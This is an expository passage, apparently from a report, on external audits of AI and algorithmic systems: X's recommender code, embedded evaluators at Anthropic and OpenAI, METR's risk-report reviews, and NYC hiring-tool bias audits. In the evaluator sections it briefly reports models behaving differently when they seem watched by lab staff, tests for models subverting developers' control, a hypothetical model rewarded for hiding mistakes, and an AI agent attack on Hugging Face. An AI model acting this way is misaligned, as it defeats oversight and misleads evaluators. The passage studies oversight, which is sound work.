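Another approach needs less help from the provider than either method. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use the summaries of reasoning that some models show alongside their answers. Before launch, an auditor trains a small addition to each model that makes its summaries favour words from a secret list. Later, the auditor can check a summary for those words without access to the provider's computers. A pass is evidence only about the summary, because the provider could generate the answer separately. The test is also less reliable if the provider has another model rewrite the summary.

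Even a perfect proof of which model ran does not show that the model behaves well. If IBM had proved in 2017 that its genuine facial analysis model was answering every request, Buolamwini and Gebru would have found the same errors. The proof may also leave out parts of the product that affect its behaviour, such as the system prompt, the filters or the threshold an employer has set.

Attestation is most useful when combined with an audit of behaviour. An auditor could test a system, record the hashes of its weights, code and settings, and publish them with the findings. Customers could then check that they were using the same version. The hashes would change with every update, even one that only corrected a spelling mistake in the system prompt, so the auditor and the provider would have to agree on which changes require a new audit.

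## Partial access: released code, research data and evaluators inside companies

A hash can show that two customers are using the same code, but not what the code does. Outsiders can sometimes learn more, because a company publishes part of its source code, is legally required to give researchers data, or lets outside evaluators work in its offices. This access lets them check claims about how a system works or how the company runs it, which they can rarely do with queries alone.

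### Tracing X's recommendations back through the code

On 31 March 2023, Twitter published much of the code behind its recommendations. Elon Musk, its owner, wrote that any interested person would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". The company, now X, has since made two substantive updates to the code, in July 2023 and September 2025. The second connected Grok, X's language model, to moderation and ranking. Bekavac and Mayer audited the 2025 version to see how much an outsider could do with it.

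When a user opens the For You timeline, X's software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. A ranking model predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to or otherwise engage with each post. The software combines these predictions into a score, adjusts the score, filters out some posts and mixes the rest with advertisements and other items.

Instead of reading the 615,000 lines in order, Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished timeline and worked backwards:

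1. They listed the components that X described as live or recently changed in its transparency pages, help pages and staff posts.
2. They opened the code that assembles the timeline and followed it to each component on the list.
3. They set aside any component that the running product never reaches.
4. They traced every signal that the remaining components use back to its source, until they found the source or the trail left the release.
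5. They classified each component by how much of it they could inspect, and recorded every lost trail as a "dead end".

The auditors used X's public statements to help decide where to look, but accepted only the code and its recorded history as evidence of how anything works. The list in step 1 could omit a component that X had never mentioned, unless the auditors came across it while following the code.

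### Code that no longer runs

Step 3, the *reachability check*, mattered a great deal because X rebuilt the For You timeline around a single main pipeline in 2025 but left three pipelines from 2023 in the published code. Nothing in the current product calls them. Their files refer to 36 settings that the 2025 release does not define. The July 2023 version defines all 36, and the references are left over from an incomplete clean-up. An auditor who did not know this might think X was hiding the values.

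One of these settings concerned accounts with verification badges. X normally showed a post to people who didn't follow its author only if someone in their network had liked it or followed the author. In 2023, verified authors were exempt from this condition by default. An auditor who found the old code in the 2025 release could wrongly report that they are still exempt.

The 2023 code also more directly favoured authors with the blue badge, which users can buy. It multiplied their posts' scores by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. By 2025, X had removed these multipliers or left them in code that no longer runs. But the ranking model still receives badge status as an input and could use it to raise or lower a post's score. The audit therefore supports the finding that a paid badge can affect a post's reach, but doesn't establish whether it does or in which direction.

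Bekavac and Mayer could see which pipelines the published code activates, but X may run something different on its servers.

### Four classes of inspectability and 13 dead ends

Bekavac and Mayer sorted components into four classes. The last column of the table covers all 13 dead ends.

| Class | What an auditor can see | Example | Where the trail leaves the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that converts an account's reputation to a score from 0 to 100 | Nowhere |
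| II: parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X uses | The factor that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow | The 30 ranking weights; the switches that turn features on; the settings and data behind reputation scores |
| III: interface only | That the code calls another service, and what comes back | The step that attaches Grok's labels to a post | The main ranking model; an alternative ranking model; the service that measures shared interests; the process that produces Grok's labels; the identifiers of Grok's topics; the index of "evergreen" videos |
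| IV: opaque | Only a name | The table that lists "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes to users | That table's source; the definitions of Grok's labels; the source of the badges other than blue; the video product behind a carousel in the timeline |

A single post can pass through several classes. For example, X might be considering whether to show a user a reply by an author who has a blue badge and whom the user doesn't follow. The code drops the reply if it is more than 48 hours old, a rule anyone can read (Class I). An external model then predicts 15 kinds of engagement (Class III), and the code adds up the predictions using weights that X sets elsewhere (Class II). If X uses the default values, the code then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the user doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves about 56% of the original score.

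The missing weights alone are enough to prevent a prediction. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while another has a 20% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply. A researcher named Messing, who examined the 2023 release, found documentation that gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. With those weights, and counting nothing else, the scores are:

- First post: 0.10 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.37
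- Second post: 0.20 + 27 × 0.001 = 0.227

The first post scores higher. If likes and replies had equal weight, the scores would be 0.11 and 0.201, and the second post would score higher. In the 2025 release, all 30 weights default to zero, so both posts would score zero.

### What the audit implies for Musk's claim

Musk's statement is a poor audit criterion because "reasonable accuracy" sets no threshold. An auditor could set one, ask volunteers to share their timelines, and count how many of the posts the code predicts correctly. But the test needs the ranking model, the weights and Grok's labels, and the 2025 release includes none of them. An outsider might still predict timelines by studying a large collection of old ones, but that would make little use of the published code.

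Musk was describing the 2023 release, not the one Bekavac and Mayer audited. But Messing had already found that the earlier release lacked key parameters and model weights, so the claim was doubtful from the start. Musk also said X would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours. At that rate, two updates to the public code in two and a half years could not keep it close to the real system. In January 2026, X published a rewritten recommender in a separate repository. Bekavac and Mayer did not examine it, so their findings don't settle whether the claim is true of that version.

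The release is more useful for checking narrower claims. For example, Grok can label a post's political inclination as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label "does not affect the recommendations", and the auditors found no filter, score adjustment or model input that used it. They also found that the software can record how many posts with each label it showed each user, though this is off by default. An outsider who could only watch timelines would probably never have thought to ask about the label. The auditors could not tell from the code whether X has turned the recording on, or whether other systems use the results.

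Publishing the weights and switches would make several Class II components fully inspectable. Grok is harder to inspect because, even with its instructions and weights, an auditor who gave it the same post again might get a different label. X labels each post only once and stores the results, so the auditor would need those stored labels to know what the recommender acted on. They are among the data that researchers may now be able to request by law.

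### Requesting data under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act provides three ways to get information from very large platforms. Regulators can require a platform to explain the design and logic of its recommender. Platforms must give eligible researchers access to data that is already public, the duty at issue in the Commission's decision against X. *Vetted researchers* can request non-public data, which comes closest to internal access.

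To qualify for vetting, a researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, show that they can keep the data secure and make the results public free of charge. A freelance journalist could therefore qualify for public data but not for internal data.

The researcher applies to a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether to approve the request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets, and it must suggest an alternative. Researchers have been able to use this procedure since October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. Its main advantage over voluntary disclosure is that a regulator, rather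 than the platform, decides who gets access.

Vetted researchers can request data only to study systemic risks in the EU or how platforms reduce them. Wanting to find out whether Musk's claim was true would not be a good enough reason on its own, but suspecting that paid badges distort political debate might be. Bekavac and Mayer point out that the Act neither mentions source code nor excludes it, so a researcher could ask for it, though a platform may well resist.

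A code audit can help researchers write a precise request, because it shows them what exists. Bekavac and Mayer suggest several requests based on their dead ends:

- To measure the effect of paid badges, researchers could ask for the ranking model's scores for matched posts with the author's badge switched on and off.
- To study Grok's political labels, they could ask for its instructions, the definition of each label, its error rates and a sample of stored labels.
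- To find out how posts become "evergreen", they could ask for the selection criteria and examples of selected posts.

The first of these is a paired-input test on the real ranking model. If X scored 1,000 posts twice and changed only the badge, any consistent difference would come from the badge. A researcher with sock puppets would struggle to match this, because after an account buys a badge, its followers and history will also have changed by the time the researcher compares its reach. However, the scores would cover only one stage, and a later filter can still remove a post with a high score.

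Internal data could also help explain results that researchers already have. Twitter's own staff studied seven countries and found that the algorithm gave the mainstream right a bigger boost than the left in all but one. A later test with sock puppets found that new accounts saw a right-leaning timeline during the 2024 US presidential election. Neither result shows whether the tilt came from the choice of candidate posts, the ranking weights or something else, but records from each stage could.

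The results so far look modest. X, the best-documented case, is still carrying out its plan for easier access to public data. On internal data, Bekavac and Mayer still describe code audits under the Act as a future opportunity. None of the earlier code audits they discuss obtained code through the Act, and their own was possible only because X had chosen to publish code.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

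Developers of advanced AI models have begun to try having outside evaluators work on the company's premises. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives the main argument for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before its release, but a model can do harm earlier, while the company is training it or using it internally. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, which nobody can test by querying a model. Apollo Research cites an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and argues that tests of the final model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

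In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators access comparable to what the company's own risk teams have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access". The companies have kept these promises to different degrees.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started work. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices and use company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can remove some information from them.

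A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors. Each has a separate agreement. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements that the assessors have described in most detail.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools and systems, much as an employee would have | Selected models, training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour | A handful of models, including their raw reasoning, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
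| Scope | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, over four months | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are any good, over six weeks |
| Publication | METR publishes, with no veto | Two reports, with limits on the use of staff conversations | One report, which cannot include results about models that OpenAI only uses internally |
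| Redaction | Anthropic can remove sensitive or proprietary information, but not a finding because it is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not a finding because it is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |

The other two agreements are with METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, since its main readers will be the people whose models it examines.

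OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than Altman's promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Still, six weeks can be enough to answer a narrow question, if not a broad one. Transluce will also publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers of its report should be able to tell whether it found no problems or lacked the access to find them.

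In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to OpenAI employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo Research, its assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might discourage employees from reporting problems. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

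Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a training run accidentally rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. If Apollo finds the same thing in the training records, it can publish. If it doesn't, and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report only that it asked and OpenAI declined. The rule keeps Apollo from publishing office gossip, but it can also block true accounts that nobody wrote down.

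The restriction on Transluce is probably more serious. Much of the case for embedded evaluators concerns models the public cannot use. Transluce will examine at least one of these, but only a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see the results. The committee may act on them, but the public will have no way to know whether its response was appropriate.

Evaluators who work inside a company may also struggle to stay independent. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, who calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, worries that evaluators will make friends with the staff and find it hard to criticise them. But he also insists that auditors need access to people above all, because a million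 documents are useless without someone to explain them. It is hard to see how a company could give auditors that access and still keep them at a distance from its staff, though short placements and separate offices might help a little.

A model can behave differently when its evaluator works inside a company. Krywko describes a Transluce study in which researchers gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work for an AI laboratory, though the effects were small on average. An evaluator using a company account may therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public gets, so tests from ordinary accounts remain necessary.

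### METR's check of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. Outsiders would normally have to take these internal accounts largely on trust. One section covers how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, which nobody can find out by querying Claude.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found problems with that section of Anthropic's February report. The report concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research, and relied heavily on a survey of staff. Only 16 people took part, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", a small error that still affected about 6% of the sample. METR did not think the report had shown that the risk was very low, but agreed with the conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the report, including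 its own tests.

In the August report, as summarised by Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe AI had yet doubled its speed. The company was less confident in that judgement than before because its models had begun to reach the top scores on its most concrete tests.

The figure of two mattered because of Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that for the company to consider progress "dramatically accelerated", its models must be improving, or it must expect them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the acceleration, as opposed to, for instance, more computing power.

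METR then examined the question using a private version of the report and a large amount of unpublished company data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The lower end is well below the threshold, which may be why METR wrote "plausible" and not "certain".

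METR also thought that AI had probably caused most of the increase. This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's August statement, which compared the current rate of progress with what it would be without AI. Suppose the earlier rate was 1, the current rate is 2, and AI accounts for 60% of the increase. Without AI, the rate would be 1.4, so AI has multiplied the speed of progress by about 1.43 (2 ÷ 1.4). Anthropic could then truthfully say that AI had not doubled its speed, even though its models were improving at twice the earlier rate. But the policy's threshold refers to the earlier rate, so a reader who relied on the August statement could easily have thought the company was further from the threshold than it was.

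Anthropic adopted a similar position within days, for a slightly different reason. In an amended stock market filing on 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Readers, including experts who might disagree with METR's judgement, cannot check most of its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also says that much of the missing evidence was open to several interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor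 Anthropic's were sure how to put it all together.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, for METR, under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had little confidential information to reveal. The later team had stronger rights and far better evidence, but could show the public much less of it.

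## Who chooses and pays the auditor, and what mandated audits have produced

Anthropic and OpenAI chose which outside evaluators to let in. A company that commissions an audit usually also pays for it, so an auditor who wants more work from that client has a reason to be lenient. This can distort results even if every auditor is honest, because clients can stop hiring the strict ones.

### Evidence from other industries

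In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues collected evidence of this problem from other kinds of audit. Car owners who can choose their inspectors tend to pick lenient ones, and they are less likely to return to an emissions testing station that fails them. Stations with more chances to sell other services passed more cars that exceeded emissions limits. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron. Many people think Andersen's fear of losing such a valuable client contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion.

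Familiarity, as well as money, can influence auditors. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. But one study found that the prospect of selling other services did not affect the reports that independent experts wrote for takeover targets, although it could lower the quality of statutory audits.

Vendors of hiring software have also influenced their own audits. HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, commissioned an audit from the consulting firm ORCAA. The auditors reviewed the documentation for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue handled the publicity and required people to sign a nondisclosure agreement before reading the report. Another vendor, Pymetrics, helped its auditors decide which questions to ask. When an audit's questions are narrow,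 an honest auditor can report accurate findings that still flatter the company.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to reduce the conflict of interest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half stayed under the existing system. For the others, the researchers changed several rules:

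- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent technicians to some plants to repeat the auditors' measurements, which they called "back-checks".
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the true figure was 59%. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average.

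Raji and colleagues attribute the greater accuracy to payment from a common fund. The common fund is probably part of the explanation, but the researchers changed payment, assignment and checking together, so the main comparison cannot show how much each contributed. A government that set up a central fund without back-checks might get a smaller improvement.

The lesson about incentives should carry over to algorithms, since auditors of hiring software also want repeat business. Back-checks are harder to copy. A technician can return to the same chimney, measure the same pollutant and compare the reading with a legal limit, but two honest auditors of an algorithm may choose different data or metrics and disagree. A back-check would work best where the law prescribes the calculation, and the checker would need the client's full records.

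Gujarat's regulator could also penalise plants that broke the limits, which gave them a reason to clean up once auditors reported accurately. More accurate audits might change much less where a bad result carries no penalty.

### Remedies for the conflict of interest

Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the auditor. They also propose an oversight board for AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron's collapse to supervise financial auditors. The board could punish auditors who break its standards and forbid auditors to sell other services to the companies they audit.

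It could also make companies change auditors regularly, but the evidence for rotation is mixed. One study of financial audits found more corrections to past accounts in the two years after a new partner took over, which suggests that a fresh look helps. But auditors also learn a client's business over time, and frequent rotation could lose that knowledge. Someone auditing housing advertisements on a large platform might need months just to understand the data.

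Accreditation has wider support. Every scheme Raji and colleagues surveyed that let the audited party choose and pay a third-party auditor required the auditor to be accredited. Training also matters for accuracy and consistency. In one study, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review improved inspections on both measures.

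A public register of audit results would stop companies from using nondisclosure agreements to hide bad ones. It would not have to reveal everything. The US accounting board, for example, keeps some of the defects it finds in audit firms private if the firms fix them within 12 months.

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that access to a system may matter only when the auditor is also independent. They warn that if a company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and has few obligations after the audit, the result may be "functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit". New York City's law on hiring tools leaves employers with much of that control.

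### What New York City requires

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". Since July 2023, the city has been able to fine employers who use an automated hiring or promotion tool without a bias audit from the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

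The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate each group's selection rate if the tool selects people, or its *scoring rate*, the proportion of the group scoring above the overall median, if the tool scores them. The auditor then calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Groups that make up less than 2% of the data can be left out.

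The scoring rate can miss differences that affect who gets a job. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, made up of 120 men and 80 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.67.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio and requires no action after a bad result. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

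**Who counts as independent.** The auditor cannot work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. Employers can hire their own auditors, so the audit fee evidently does not count as a financial interest. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. A vendor can also commission an audit of its own tool, and its customers can use the results.

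**What data the auditor receives.** The audit should normally use records of how the tool has treated real candidates. An employer can rely on records pooled from several employers if it contributed some of its own or is using the tool for the first time. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data, for which the city has set no requirements. The auditor is not allowed to guess candidates' race or sex from other information, such as their names.

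Pooling employers' records can hide discrimination at one of them. Suppose a large employer's tool selects 400 of 1,000 white applicants and 400 of 1,000 Black applicants. A small employer uses the same tool with different settings and selects 40 of 100 white applicants and 20 of 100 Black applicants. The small employer's impact ratio is 0.5, but the ratio for the pooled records is 0.95. Pooling records from different jobs can have the same effect. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study of how hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

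### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, points out that two employers could use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. If there are only two factors, the law would cover a tool whose score gets 51% of the weight but not one whose score gets 49%.

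Campaigners who commented on the draft rules often asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" condition from this definition, because it would let employers declare themselves exempt. Companies wanted to keep it, and the city did. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* reports that several clients of one lawyer shelved their audits after the city published its final definition in April 2023.

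The law also does not cover searches for people who have not applied for a specific job, so a similar law in Barcelona might not have covered the searches by the city's hiring service.

### How few audits employers published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students posed as job seekers and checked 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

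The students could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, or may have decided that theirs was exempt. Others may have sent notices by email, posted an audit where the students did not find it, or still been waiting for an auditor. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance."

An employer may also have commissioned an audit and kept it private. The maximum fine for one violation lasting a year is $547,500, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. An employer whose audit shows a low impact ratio might therefore risk the fine rather than publish evidence for a lawsuit. If employers do this, the published audits make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

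Later searches found more audits, but not many. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) counted around 25 companies with audits in September 2024. It also reported that some employers had stopped using the tools, even though the city had not taken action against anyone. Dropping biased tools could help applicants, but the law does not require employers to check whether the recruiters who replace the tools are any fairer.

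### What the auditors said

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts involved with the law. Most of the auditors liked its aims but did not think it worked very well.

Getting data was one of the auditors' main difficulties. Vendors often hold the records, and some refused to share them because they considered their systems proprietary or the data sensitive. Nondisclosure agreements between vendors and employers also made access harder. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. The same auditor said the city gave so little guidance on choosing data that a dishonest auditor could easily pick records that gave excellent results.

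Auditors also described practices that appear to break the rules. Some early audits were done by another department of the employer's organisation. The employer considered that department independent, but the city's guidance excludes anyone who works for the employer. Auditors often inferred applicants' race or sex from their names, which the guidance also forbids. One client had no data on gender and assumed a 50/50 split because the US population is roughly half male and half female.

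The interviewees disagreed about whether auditors should advise their clients. Several firms sold other services, such as AI ethics training or help with data management, and two interviewees said this work paid better than audits. Others thought giving advice was incompatible with independence. One auditor said close cooperation had improved clients' data and made better audits possible. Even if so, a client could get the same help from a different firm, and the auditor would then have no advisory contract to lose.

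Groves and colleagues invited 42 people, and not every firm with a published audit agreed to take part. The interviews are good evidence that these problems occur, but they do not show how common the problems are.

### What 116 audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, had one. The most common auditors were Holistic AI and DCI Consulting, each with 20% of the reports, and BABL AI with 16%.

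Three-quarters of the reports used records of real candidates, and 16% used test data. Some of the test data could not have revealed anything about the tool. One audit replaced candidates' scores with random numbers. About half of any large group will then score above the median, so the impact ratio will be close to 1 however biased the tool is. In another audit's test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

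Some audits that used real records were hard to interpret too. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on HireVue's tools seemed to contain some of the same results. Pooling data from several employers could explain this, and the law allows it. But someone applying to JetBlue could not tell from its report how the tool had treated JetBlue's own applicants.

Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below the four-fifths (0.8) benchmark. All the low ratios involved race, or race and sex together. *Null Compliance* collected a smaller set of audits, in which 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. The two figures are compatible because the first counts audits and the second counts ratios. The smaller set had 386 ratios in 13 distinct reports, or about 30 per report, so if 4% were low, an average report would contain about one low ratio. Both a vendor advertising the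 96% and a critic saying that most audits showed a possible problem could therefore be telling the truth.

Auditors also calculated the ratios differently, generally differing in which groups they included when choosing the highest rate. Under the city's rules, no ratio should be above 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that was.

**Missing demographic data.** In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several had far more applicants with missing data than without. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *x* applicants have missing data, and all of them belong to one group, that group's true selection rate must lie between these limits:

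- Lowest rate: number known to be selected ÷ (number of known applicants + *x*)
- Highest rate: (number known to be selected + *x*) ÷ (number of known applicants + *x*)

Suppose a tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 360 of 1,000 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 500 applicants did not state their sex. If all 500 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 24%, if the tool selected none of the 500, to 57%, if it selected all of them. The impact ratio could then be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.43.

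The ratio could be lower than 0.6, because that calculation keeps the men's rate fixed. If 250 of the missing applicants were men whom the tool selected and 250 were women whom it rejected, the ratio would be 0.55.

By this method, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues recognise that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%. These figures don't estimate how many tools discriminate, but they suggest that auditors should report a range rather than a single ratio when much of the data is missing.

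An employer could narrow the range by reporting how many applicants with missing data the tool selected. The employer could also encourage more applicants to answer questions about race and sex, though they may reasonably worry about how their answers will be used.

Two of the study's six authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination in hiring. The researchers published their data and code, so people who distrust their conclusions can check them. They could not include audits that employers kept private, and some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. Of the 25 reports they found from 2023, only 13 were followed by one from 2024, although the law requires employers that still use a tool to renew its audit every year.

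### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

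The 17 were not proven violations, and a single company could account for several of them. Still, the difference is too large to put down to judgement. City staff had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had broken the law. The Comptroller's review worked much like a back-check in Gujarat, except that it tested the regulator's work as well as the companies'.

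The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In June 2025, Commissioner Mayuga told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The Comptroller's auditors found one reason when they made test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. If real complaints were lost at the same rate, the department would have received only one in four.

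Complaints would be a poor guide even with a working helpline. Applicants rarely know that software has rejected them and cannot compare their treatment with anyone else's. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems such as bad street conditions to a 311 service. If the same is true of hiring, the city may hear least from some of the people the law is meant to protect.

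Mayuga, who led the department at the time, said that it lacked expertise in AI and discrimination, and that the city gave it no new resources when the law passed. This helps explain the weak enforcement and shows the risk of having a consumer protection agency enforce a technical law without the staff to check the calculations.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints correctly, train staff, write formal procedures, and interview companies or ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. A demonstration could help the department judge whether an employer was right to call a tool exempt, which it cannot learn from a published audit.

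WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department gained money, staff and a new research and analytics division in 2026. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale advises companies to list their hiring tools, and DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* tells employers to expect stronger enforcement. Both firms sell services to worried employers, so their warnings are weak evidence of what the city will do.

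The rules have changed less. The consumer protection chapter of the *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, lists planned rules on hidden fees and subscriptions but none on hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how such tools affect the city's employees but doesn't change what private employers must do.

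Illinois regulates the result more directly. Since January 2026, its human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). An Illinois employer therefore cannot comply just by publishing a bad ratio. But an audit is still one of the few ways to detect the discrimination.

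### Self-assessment and commissioned audits in Europe

The European Union's AI Act will let most providers of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, assess their own compliance, which is closer to an internal audit than an external one. Some biometric systems will need approval from a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. AI in products such as medical devices will follow those products' existing procedures, which often involve a notified body. The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, but the national authority can withdraw the designation of a body that does poor work.

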